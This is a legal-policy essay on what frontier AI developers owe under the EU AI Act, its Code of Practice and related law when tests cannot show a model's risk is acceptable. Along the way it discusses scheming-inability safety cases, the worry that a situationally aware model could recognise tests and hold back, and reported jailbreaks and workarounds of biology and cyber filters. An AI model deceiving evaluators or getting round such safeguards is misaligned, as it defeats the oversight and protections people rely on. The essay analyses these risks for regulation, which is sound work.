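# Legal consequences when a frontier AI developer cannot demonstrate acceptable risk

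## When a developer cannot show that its model is safe enough

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains and releases the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a release, these companies test whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The tests now often give no clear answer, which leaves the developer in an evidence gap where it can show neither that the risk is acceptable nor that it is unacceptable. The developer's legal obligations then depend on where it releases the model and what happens afterwards. The main sources of law are the EU AI Act (2024) and its Code of Practice (2025), California's SB 53 (2025), New York's RAISE Act (2025), the law of negligence, and the EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026.

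### Safety cases and inability arguments

The most demanding way to justify a release is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from safety engineering, traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers there start the document at the beginning of development and maintain it until they decommission the plant. They often draw it as a diagram, with one claim at the top ("this reactor is acceptably safe to run on this site"), smaller claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. Because the argument is for a stated use, a safety case for a model with filters does not cover the same model without them. The burden of proof is on whoever makes the case, so a reviewer who finds a hole in it does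 not have to prove that the reactor will fail.

The simplest safety case for an AI model rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one. Its top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not do serious harm even if it tried. Several capability "red lines" support this claim, each backed by test results that place the model short of it. If the argument holds, nobody needs to trust the model's intentions, the company's filters or the users. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) ranks inability as the easiest of four arguments to make and notes that developers have mostly relied on it. The harder ones are that outside controls would contain a capable model, that the model would not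 do harm although it could, and that a trustworthy AI system can vouch for the model.

Developers cannot rely on a model's inability forever, because models improve. They can also lose the evidence of inability while the model is still incapable. A model that cannot answer questions about growing a virus almost certainly cannot guide someone through growing one, so failing an easy test is good evidence of inability. But passing it is poor evidence of capability, since a written protocol is a long way from a working pathogen. Once a model starts passing, the developer has no proof either way. Harder tests, such as trials with human teams, are slow and small, and nobody can run the decisive one, which would be to make the weapon.

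Models may also come to notice when they are being tested. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument is that severe harm from scheming would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. The reviewers found it unusually explicit compared with other published justifications. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which tries to build on the argument, lists many objections. One is that a situationally aware model could recognise a test and change its behaviour. Another is that the evidence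 for both abilities comes from the same method, so a flaw in that method would weaken both parts of the argument at once. Many of the objections would defeat a case based on inability alone. The newer case withstands them because it also relies on controls and other safeguards, and the paper gives good reason to drop the inability argument altogether.

### What developers have done when they could not tell

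Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company could not rule out that the model could help a novice make a far more destructive weapon. Anthropic released the model under a stricter tier of protections and argued in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that they met its own standard. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 that August. It lacked "definitive evidence" that the reasoning version of the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but classed it as "High" capability as a precaution and switched on the matching safeguards.

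The fullest account of such doubt is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that it released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon, so it assumed that the model could. It judged that the model could not stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, but called this judgment much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

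The evidence on the second question was mixed. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without plant-disease specialists beat all three teams that had them, and the graders estimated that the same work would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. In another trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also had no way to test in practice whether the model's biological designs would work. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers (automatic filters) that send risky biology requests to a weaker model, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model, with significant uncertainty.

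Three months later, Anthropic was no more certain. Its *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Mythos 5.1, repeats the "difficult to say" sentence. It also describes a panel of chemists in which two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and a third gave it zero out of four. The scoring method for an automated test of DNA design could fail workable approaches and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. Anthropic kept the safeguards as they were. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general release of Fable 5.2 in November again depended on the biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

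With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, tests did settle the question of capability. Astra crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack, which covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI slowed development and, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports, paused one kind of training for two weeks while it hardened its research environments. It then released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. So even a proven dangerous capability does not by itself make the risk unacceptable, because the risk also depends on the safeguards.

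Evidence about safeguards can also fail. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had left some traffic without those filters for eleven months and downgraded its February verdict as a result. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), which is close to a safety case in form. The report's argument about misaligned models consists of eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. The claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which a regulator or judge would have to turn into a yes-or-no decision.

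### Unacceptable, unproven, disputed

A developer that wants to release a model may be in one of three legal positions. In the clearest, the evidence shows that the remaining risk exceeds what the applicable standard allows, even with every safeguard in place. A company that released a model despite such evidence could argue little except that no rule prohibited the release. Astra is not such a case, because OpenAI's position was that its protections were sufficient.

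A developer has an evidence gap in the full sense when it can show neither that the risk is acceptable nor that it is unacceptable. This happens when the evidence is inconclusive about both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. Doubt about capabilities alone is not enough, because a developer can assume the worst about the model and rely on the safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. If the safeguards are demonstrably good, the risk is acceptable whatever the model can do.

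Developer and regulator may also dispute the evidence, whereas in an evidence gap they may agree on every fact. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both versions, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone to comply. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) instead describes a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any such technique. The company conceded that someone would probably find a broad way round its safeguards one day. The government withdrew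 the order on 30 June after Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports, but this left open who had been right about the workaround. In such a dispute, the pressing legal question is whose assessment governs in the meantime, and how closely a court may review it.

### Five kinds of rule

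The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In most lawsuits it matters only in close cases, but it can decide the outcome when a developer cannot show that its model is safe enough. Lawmakers and courts have five broad ways of dealing with a dangerous release, and the burden falls differently under each.

Under a rule of prior approval, the developer must satisfy an authority before it releases a model. Medicines are regulated this way: the manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and effective, and cannot sell it if the trial is inconclusive. A developer without enough evidence therefore cannot release its model until it has that evidence, even if the model is harmless. The order against Fable 5 had a similar effect, though it came after the release. Anthropic needed a licence to export the model until the Commerce Department declared one "no longer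 required" in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

If the law bans releasing models whose risk exceeds a set standard, a developer may release a model without prior approval, and an authority that objects must ordinarily prove that the risk was too high. If it cannot, the release stands. The wording of the ban can shift this burden of proof. A rule against releasing a model that "poses an unreasonable risk" leaves the burden with the authority. If the rule instead allows release only when the developer has shown that the risk is acceptable, the burden moves to the developer, who breaches the rule by releasing the model without having shown this.

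Even under the first wording, the authority has an argument, because risk is a matter of probability, and uncertainty about a model's capability can be part of that probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 to 50 percent chance that a model can give expert-level help, that such help would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack in a given year, and that the attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is between one and five deaths a year. A court that considers even one expected death a year too many could condemn the release without learning what the model can do. The developer can reply that nobody can defend the 1 in 1,000 figure, and that a party with the burden of proof cannot discharge it with a guess. That reply seems strong as long as there is no better evidence for the figure.

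If the law imposes a duty to follow a process, the developer must assess the risk, test, mitigate and keep records. To prove a breach, the authority must show that the developer skipped a step or did one badly. A company can do all of this properly and still not know whether its model is dangerous, so that uncertainty alone does not breach the duty. It may trigger further steps, such as more tests or outside evaluators. The hard question is how much effort is enough. Uncertainty that remains after the best available testing is quite different from uncertainty that remains because the company ran only a few inexpensive tests.

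A duty to disclose is lighter still. The developer must publish a truthful account of its tests and safeguards, and the authority has to prove a falsehood or an omission. A company that cannot show its model is safe enough may still release it, as long as it admits this. It risks a penalty if it claims "our model cannot help with biological weapons" after inconclusive tests, but saying that this is "difficult to say with full confidence" carries little legal risk. The rule's weakness is that a company that tests less has less to disclose.

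Liability law applies only after harm occurs, so it does not prevent the release. The injured, or the families of the dead, must ordinarily prove that the developer was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the injury. Until harm occurs, the developer's inability to show that its model is safe enough has no effect under liability law, except on its insurance and its lawyers' advice. Afterwards, the documents that record this inability become evidence that the developer foresaw the danger. They are much less help in proving causation. If someone used the model in an attack, then unless a statute presumes the link, the claimants must show that the attacker would probably have failed without it, which is close to the question the developer could not answer before the release.

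### The example developer

Suppose a company, called the example developer here, has its headquarters in California, yearly revenue in the billions of dollars, and customers in New York and across the EU. It has signed the Code of Practice. The company used more than 10^26 operations to train its new model and wants to release it to the public on 15 December 2026. Some of its expert testers rated the model's help with a biological weapon as equal to a specialist's, while others found it useless. The model does well on the automated tests, but nobody has built what it designed, because that would mean building a weapon. The company has added filters to the model. In the few weeks available, outside testers got partly round the filters several times but never fully, and the company cannot say whether a patient attacker would do better. Its board has a one-page summary, according to which the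 tests do not settle whether the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, or whether the filters would stop someone who sought that help.

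## The EU AI Act of 2024: a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, mainly requires developers of the most capable models to follow a process. They must test the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act's own text sets no limit on the risk that may remain. A developer that lacks evidence that a model's risk is acceptable must therefore act on its doubts, but need not resolve them before release.

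### Which models fall under the duties

The duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from before the Code of Practice was final, cites recital 110 of the Act and gives lower barriers to developing biological weapons as an example of systemic risk.

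The definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable effects, so it does not require proof that a model is dangerous. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a 10 percent chance that a model can give expert-level help counts toward the risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, kept both definitions. A developer could still object that a risk is not "specific to" high-impact capabilities if older models give the same help, but it would need to compare its model with those models to show this, and inconclusive tests are a poor basis for a comparison.

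Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as having an equivalent impact based on factors such as its number of users and its access to tools. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Article 52 allows the developer to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission must reject the argument if the developer cannot substantiate it. Inconclusive tests therefore cannot remove a model from the category at this stage.

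### Four duties and no acceptable level of risk

Article 55(1), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, imposes four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" that may stem from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

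The duty covers "possible" systemic risks, so a developer cannot put off mitigation until someone proves that its model has a dangerous capability. A company would breach the duty if its tests left open whether its model could help with a biological weapon and it released the model without any safeguards.

The Act requires cybersecurity to be "adequate", which is vague, but sets no standard for how much mitigation is enough. The better reading is that mitigation must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the harm. Article 1 gives a high level of protection of health and safety as one of the Act's aims, and Article 56 requires the risk measures in codes of practice to be proportionate to the risks. A court is unlikely to accept a literal reading, under which any real reduction in risk would be enough, even from a filter that stopped one dangerous request in a thousand.

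Even proportionate mitigation can leave a large risk if the harm is severe and the available safeguards are weak. One could argue that the developer must then withhold the model, since withholding is also a form of mitigation, and the most reliable one. I find nothing in Article 55 that excludes or clearly supports this argument.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but cannot create obligations, weigh somewhat against it.

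Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* prints the two relevant recitals, 114 and 115, beside the article. Recital 114 calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", a timing requirement that Article 55 does not state, and for continued assessment after release. Under Recital 115, a developer whose model causes a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks" must track the incident and report it. The drafters evidently thought that a developer could make the required efforts and still have a serious incident, which fits a duty of effort better than a duty to achieve a safe result.

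Article 55 requires the developer to produce some of the evidence used in a safety case, such as evaluation results and records of adversarial testing, but not the safety case itself, which would also argue from this evidence that the model is acceptably safe. The developer must notify the Commission, and the Commission expects discussions to begin early in development, but the Act does not require the developer to get approval or wait for a reply before releasing the model.

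### Where the Act does set a limit

The Act sets different rules for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment or law enforcement, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 9 requires the company to reduce the risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Before marketing the system, the company must also complete a conformity assessment, which Article 3(20) defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the requirements. The company's technical documentation must demonstrate to the authorities that the system meets them. A company that did all of this thoroughly would have most of a safety case.

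Even so, this is seldom prior approval of the kind medicines need. Companies assess most of the sensitive uses themselves, and outside bodies are involved mainly for regulated products and some biometric systems. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems that companies build on their own models. Under the new Article 75(1e), in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the assessment must verify that the system may go on the market. The AI Office can therefore block a biometric system before it reaches its first customer, but it has no such role for the general-purpose model underneath.

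The Omnibus also added a release ban that depends on the quality of a system's safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited the release of AI systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent this. According to Recital 12 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A company that did not know how well its filters worked would have serious difficulty meeting that standard.

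The same lawmakers left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The contrast suggests that Article 55 does not implicitly ban release, since the EU's legislators write such bans explicitly when they want them. The inference is not conclusive, because lawmakers may have preferred to leave to a code of practice the harder judgment of whether a system's design for a pathogen works, which nobody can safely check, while anyone can see whether a system produces a forbidden image. Still, the contrast makes it difficult to read "mitigate" as "do not release unless the risk is acceptable".

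### Who has to show compliance

Article 55(2) gives developers several ways to show that they comply with the four duties. A developer may rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once there is a standard, a developer that complies with it is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. A developer that uses neither route "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

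This wording seems to put the burden of proof on the developer, and for companies outside the Code it largely does. They must demonstrate compliance, and the Commission assesses what they submit. A company that released a model and could not persuasively explain its measures would breach the paragraph, even if the Commission had no evidence that the model was dangerous.

The company must, however, demonstrate its means of compliance, meaning the tests, safeguards and procedures by which it carries out the four duties. In its answers, the Commission likewise expects developers outside the Code to adopt measures that are "adequate, effective, and proportionate". Since the duties set no acceptable level of risk, a developer could in principle show that its measures are adequate while admitting that it does not know what its model can do. Doubt about the safeguards is more damaging, because it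 is hard to call a filter adequate if nobody can estimate how often it fails.

The argument is weaker for companies that have signed the Code, because they "may rely" on it to demonstrate compliance and the paragraph requires nothing further of them. But recital 41 of the Omnibus confirms that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission can still find that a signatory has breached Article 55.

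The European Commission would still have to establish the breach. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs its proceedings against developers, even an urgent order requires a "prima facie finding of an infringement", that is, a finding that there appears to be one. The regulation also preserves the Commission's right to use information "necessary to prove an infringement". This is compatible with Article 55(2), because for a company outside the Code the infringement may be the failure to demonstrate adequate measures. Proving that a company's file is unconvincing is much easier than proving that its model is dangerous.

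The Omnibus abolished the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. But Article 55(2) still refers to developers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice". Read literally, it would require a company that had signed a code without formal approval to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, as non-signatories must. Recital 41 shows that this was not the intention, because it says developers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), apparently by mistake for 55(2). A court would probably follow the intention.

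### When the rules apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, therefore has two more years to comply than GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025.

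The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these dates, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 9. The rules for the sensitive uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. So as of December 2026, the Act's only explicit requirement that remaining risk be acceptable does not yet bind anyone.

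### The example developer under Article 55

The example developer used more than 10^26 operations to train its model, over ten times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer should have notified the Commission during training at the latest. Its tests neither establish nor rule out that the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the developer has no realistic prospect of showing that the model poses no systemic risk. From the model's release on 15 December 2026, all four duties apply and the Commission can enforce them.

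The uncertainty in the board's summary is not in itself a breach. The company has tested the model, identified a possible systemic risk and added filters against it. The Commission could not reasonably object that nobody built what the model designed. It would do better to ask why outside testers had only a few weeks, and what the company did after they partly bypassed the filters. If the company released the model without trying to repair the weaknesses they found, it could be accused of finding a risk and failing to mitigate it. If it repaired what it could and tested again, Article 55 would probably allow the release, even if the board still did not know whether a patient attacker would succeed.

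If the company had not signed the Code, it would also have to demonstrate to the Commission that its measures were adequate, and a one-page summary admitting that the filters might not work would not do that. But it did sign, and so accepted a stricter condition for release than any in Article 55.

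## The EU Code of Practice of 2025: release only if the risk is acceptable

The Code of Practice contains the release condition that Article 55 lacks. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter commits to releasing a model only once it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If it cannot determine this, it must hold the model back. The rule is fairly weak because the company sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk and may withdraw its signature at any time.

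Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has ten commitments, each with numbered measures. Commitments 2 to 4 cover the decision on whether to release a model.

### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory starts by listing the systemic risks that could stem from its model. It must include four, even if it thinks the model probably could not contribute to them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company writes scenarios for each risk, such as a few people with some laboratory training using the model to make and spread a known pathogen.

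The company then collects evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as records of past incidents or the abilities of rival products. The rest comes from testing the model with methods that are at least state of the art, meaning at the forefront of research and beyond common industry practice. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios would be. The company uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Under Measure 3.4, the estimate can be in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

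Measure 4.1 requires the company to describe and justify its criteria for judging whether the estimated risk is acceptable. It must do so in its Safety and Security Framework, the standing document in which a signatory explains how it manages risk. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company might set one tier at helping a novice reproduce a known pathogen, and a higher one at doing the work of a rare specialist. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must also outline the safeguards that each tier calls for and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. A company may still be able to release a model that reaches a tier, but it needs the matching safeguards before it can call the risk acceptable.

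Finally, the company applies its criteria with a safety margin, the Code's main way of dealing with uncertainty. The margin must allow for the model improving after the tests, the tests missing some of its abilities, and someone getting round the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tier begins at a score of 70 percent on a test of laboratory skills and the model scores 63 percent. If better prompting has raised the scores of earlier models by up to 10 points, the company should treat the tier as reached.

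Under this rule, uncertainty about a model's capability moves it into a higher tier, and uncertainty about a filter reduces how much the developer can rely on it. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it assumed that Fable 5 could help make a known weapon and relied on its safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size, so a company under commercial pressure may decide that a narrow margin is appropriate.

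### When a risk is "not determined to be acceptable"

Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are "not determined to be acceptable", or the company can foresee that this will soon be the case, it must take steps to make them acceptable before it proceeds. It must withhold the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". It must also add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment.

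The drafters applied the release rule to risks "not determined to be acceptable", which includes risks that nobody has managed to determine either way. If the rule covered only risks that a company had determined to be unacceptable, a developer with inconclusive tests could go ahead. The wording is unlikely to be a slip, because the drafters used the same phrase in Measure 1.2 and used the alternative in Measure 3.5, which has companies monitor after release for signs that a risk "could be determined to not be acceptable".

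The chapter's recital on the precautionary principle supports this reading. Signatories recognise the principle's importance, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data" does not yet allow a complete assessment. This description fits a model whose pathogen designs nobody can safely test. But the recital's only practical conclusion is that companies should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. A release ban would be hard to justify from the recital alone, so the argument rests mainly on the wording of Measure 4.2.

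The Code does not specify how much evidence a company needs before it may determine that a risk is acceptable. A determination is a conclusion, which a company can reach without proof. A developer that does not know what its model can do may still conclude that the risk is acceptable, provided that its criteria, margin and safeguards support the conclusion. It may not release the model without reaching a conclusion, and the quality of that conclusion depends on the reasons it has to give.

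The condition continues to apply after release. If something materially undermines the company's reasons for calling the risk acceptable, the company must repeat the full assessment. If the new assessment does not show that the risk is acceptable, Measure 4.2 applies again, and the company may have to restrict the model or take it off the market. The words "as necessary" allow milder steps. For example, a company that discovers a way around its biology filter could limit biology questions to vetted users while it repairs the filter.

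### The Model Report and the safety case

The signatory gives its reasons in the Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires a "detailed justification" of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins. The signatory must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification "would no longer hold". For a biological risk, one such condition might be that someone publishes a reliable way to bypass the filters. The signatory must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

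This is close to a safety case, though the Code never uses the term. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a safety case covers claims, evidence and "defeaters", which are conditions under which the argument might fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that engineers assess how much confidence the argument deserves. The Model Report has at least a partial counterpart to each element of a safety case except the sub-claims.

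| Element of a safety case | Counterpart in the Model Report |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| Stated use and environment | Expected uses, the versions on offer, and assumptions about how others will build on the model |
| Sub-claims that connect the claim to the evidence | None prescribed |
| Evidence | All relevant test results, random samples of the model's outputs, available reports by outside evaluators |
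| Defeaters | Foreseeable conditions that would end the justification, and the limitations of the safeguards |
| Assessment of confidence | Details of the safety margin |
| Maintenance over the system's life | Updates when the justification weakens, and regular ones for the most capable models |

The lack of sub-claims matters most, because a company could attach 300 pages of test results to a five-page justification and never show which result supports which step. The AI Office would have to reconstruct the argument before it could find the weak point. A safety case for the same model would include a separate claim that the filters stop a patient attacker, and a reader could see at once if little evidence supported it.

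The Code's defeaters are also limited to future events. The conditions under which a justification "would no longer hold" include a new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) or a new tool that extends the model's abilities. A safety engineer would also list reasons why the argument may be wrong today, for example that the model recognised the tests and held back. Measure 7.3 partly addresses this, because the company must describe the limitations of its safeguards and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. Under the Code, companies must also minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers. But the Code does not require a company to set out the best case against its own conclusion.

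The Model Report requires more evidence than a safety case. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, the writer of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that would make a credible argument. A signatory must hand over all relevant results, including unfavorable ones, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. It must also model how the harm could come about. These requirements make it harder to choose only the tests that the model passed. A full safety case would also take a lot of work, since the same paper warns that a robust one for frontier AI would be extremely intricate and rest on assumptions that need significant research.

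### When the AI Office sees the reasons

Under the Code, a company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and the Office is not guaranteed time to object. Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the Office access to the Model Report by the time it releases the model, so it could send the report on the morning of the launch. The report must be unredacted except where national security law requires redactions.

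If the AI Office considers that a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must then supply an interim report without delay that includes the justification from Measure 7.2 and describes any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The test results, samples and outside evaluators' reports can follow. So for about three weeks, the Office may have the company's conclusion and reasons without the evidence needed to check them, while the public is already using the model. The assessment itself must still be complete before release.

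The Office sees the criteria somewhat sooner. A signatory must approve its Framework internally within four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the Framework to the Office within five business days of approval. If a company has set no tier for biological weapons, or has set one far too high, the Office can notice before the launch.

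The company may also have to submit its report before it publicly launches the model. The European Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential for a product or service that the company provides to others in the EU. A developer that runs a new model behind an existing product may therefore have already placed it on the market without announcing it.

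After release, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident, a near miss, or better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. For its most capable models, the company must send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is due within a month. If the company changes a released model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

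### "Similarly safe" to an older model

Appendix 2 lets a company take a shortcut if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing "safe reference model". The company compares the two models one systemic risk at a time. The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and there is no other known reason to expect a material increase in risk.

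Under Measure 4.2, the company must still determine that the risks of a model that qualifies are acceptable. However, it does not have to use outside evaluators for the risk in question or publish a summary of the Model Report. The company is making what *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls a comparative argument, which shows that a system behaves no worse than a comparator and so depends on how good the comparator is.

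The weakness is in how a model becomes a reference. It must either go through the Code's full assessment, with a Model Report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out. A company may use such an older model if it knows enough about it and has no other "reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 could fit this description. When Anthropic released it in May 2025, the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This doubt is not a reason to believe that the risk is unacceptable, especially as Anthropic had added safeguards. Inconclusive evidence about an older model therefore counts in the developer's favour, although it would count against the developer under Measure 4.2.

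The safety margin does not solve this problem. Companies must allow for uncertainty in their knowledge of the reference model and in the comparison with it, but Appendix 2 does not require a margin for the possibility that the reference model was itself unsafe.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which everyone measures risk against a shifting baseline and the absolute level rises unnoticed. In theory, a company could treat each new model as similarly safe to the last while the risk rose slightly every time. Appendix 2 probably prevents this, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that took the "similarly safe" shortcut has skipped parts of it. The shortcut is also of little use for a company's best new model, which will normally score higher than its predecessors. It matters more for the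 cheaper models released alongside it.

### Developers marking their own work

The obvious objection to the Code is that developers set the standard for acceptable risk, assess their own models and judge whether they meet it. The Code does not define acceptable risk, and its glossary circularly defines acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies choose their own level of risk and that people might disagree about that level, and observes that commercial interests could easily interfere with caution.

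*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that traditional safety management judges risk by the severity and likelihood of the harm that remains after safeguards, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. The Code follows the developers' practice. A signatory must estimate probability and severity, but it does not have to define its risk tiers in terms of either. It could therefore estimate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a deadly attack and have no limit to compare that figure with.

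CSET replies that companies must define their tiers in advance, and so cannot adjust their tolerance when a release is at stake. This is only partly true, because Measure 1.3 lets a company update its Framework as appropriate and does not explicitly forbid lowering a standard shortly before a launch. The company would have to explain the change in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, which usefully exposes convenient changes but does not prevent them.

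Measure 4.1 provides a better answer to the objection. The company must justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The tiers must also be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If a company's highest tier for biological weapons were a model that could build a pathogen without any human help, the AI Office could reply that this tier was unsuitable, since people would be in danger long before a model reached it. The Office would not need to know what the company's model could do to make this argument.

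As a second check, Appendix 3.5 requires qualified evaluators who are independent of the company, financially and otherwise, to test the model for each systemic risk. A company is exempt if its model counts as similarly safe, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. In the latter case, it must treat the missing tests as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators cannot veto a release, but the company must tell the AI Office whether and how their findings influenced its decision, which makes a bad result awkward to ignore.

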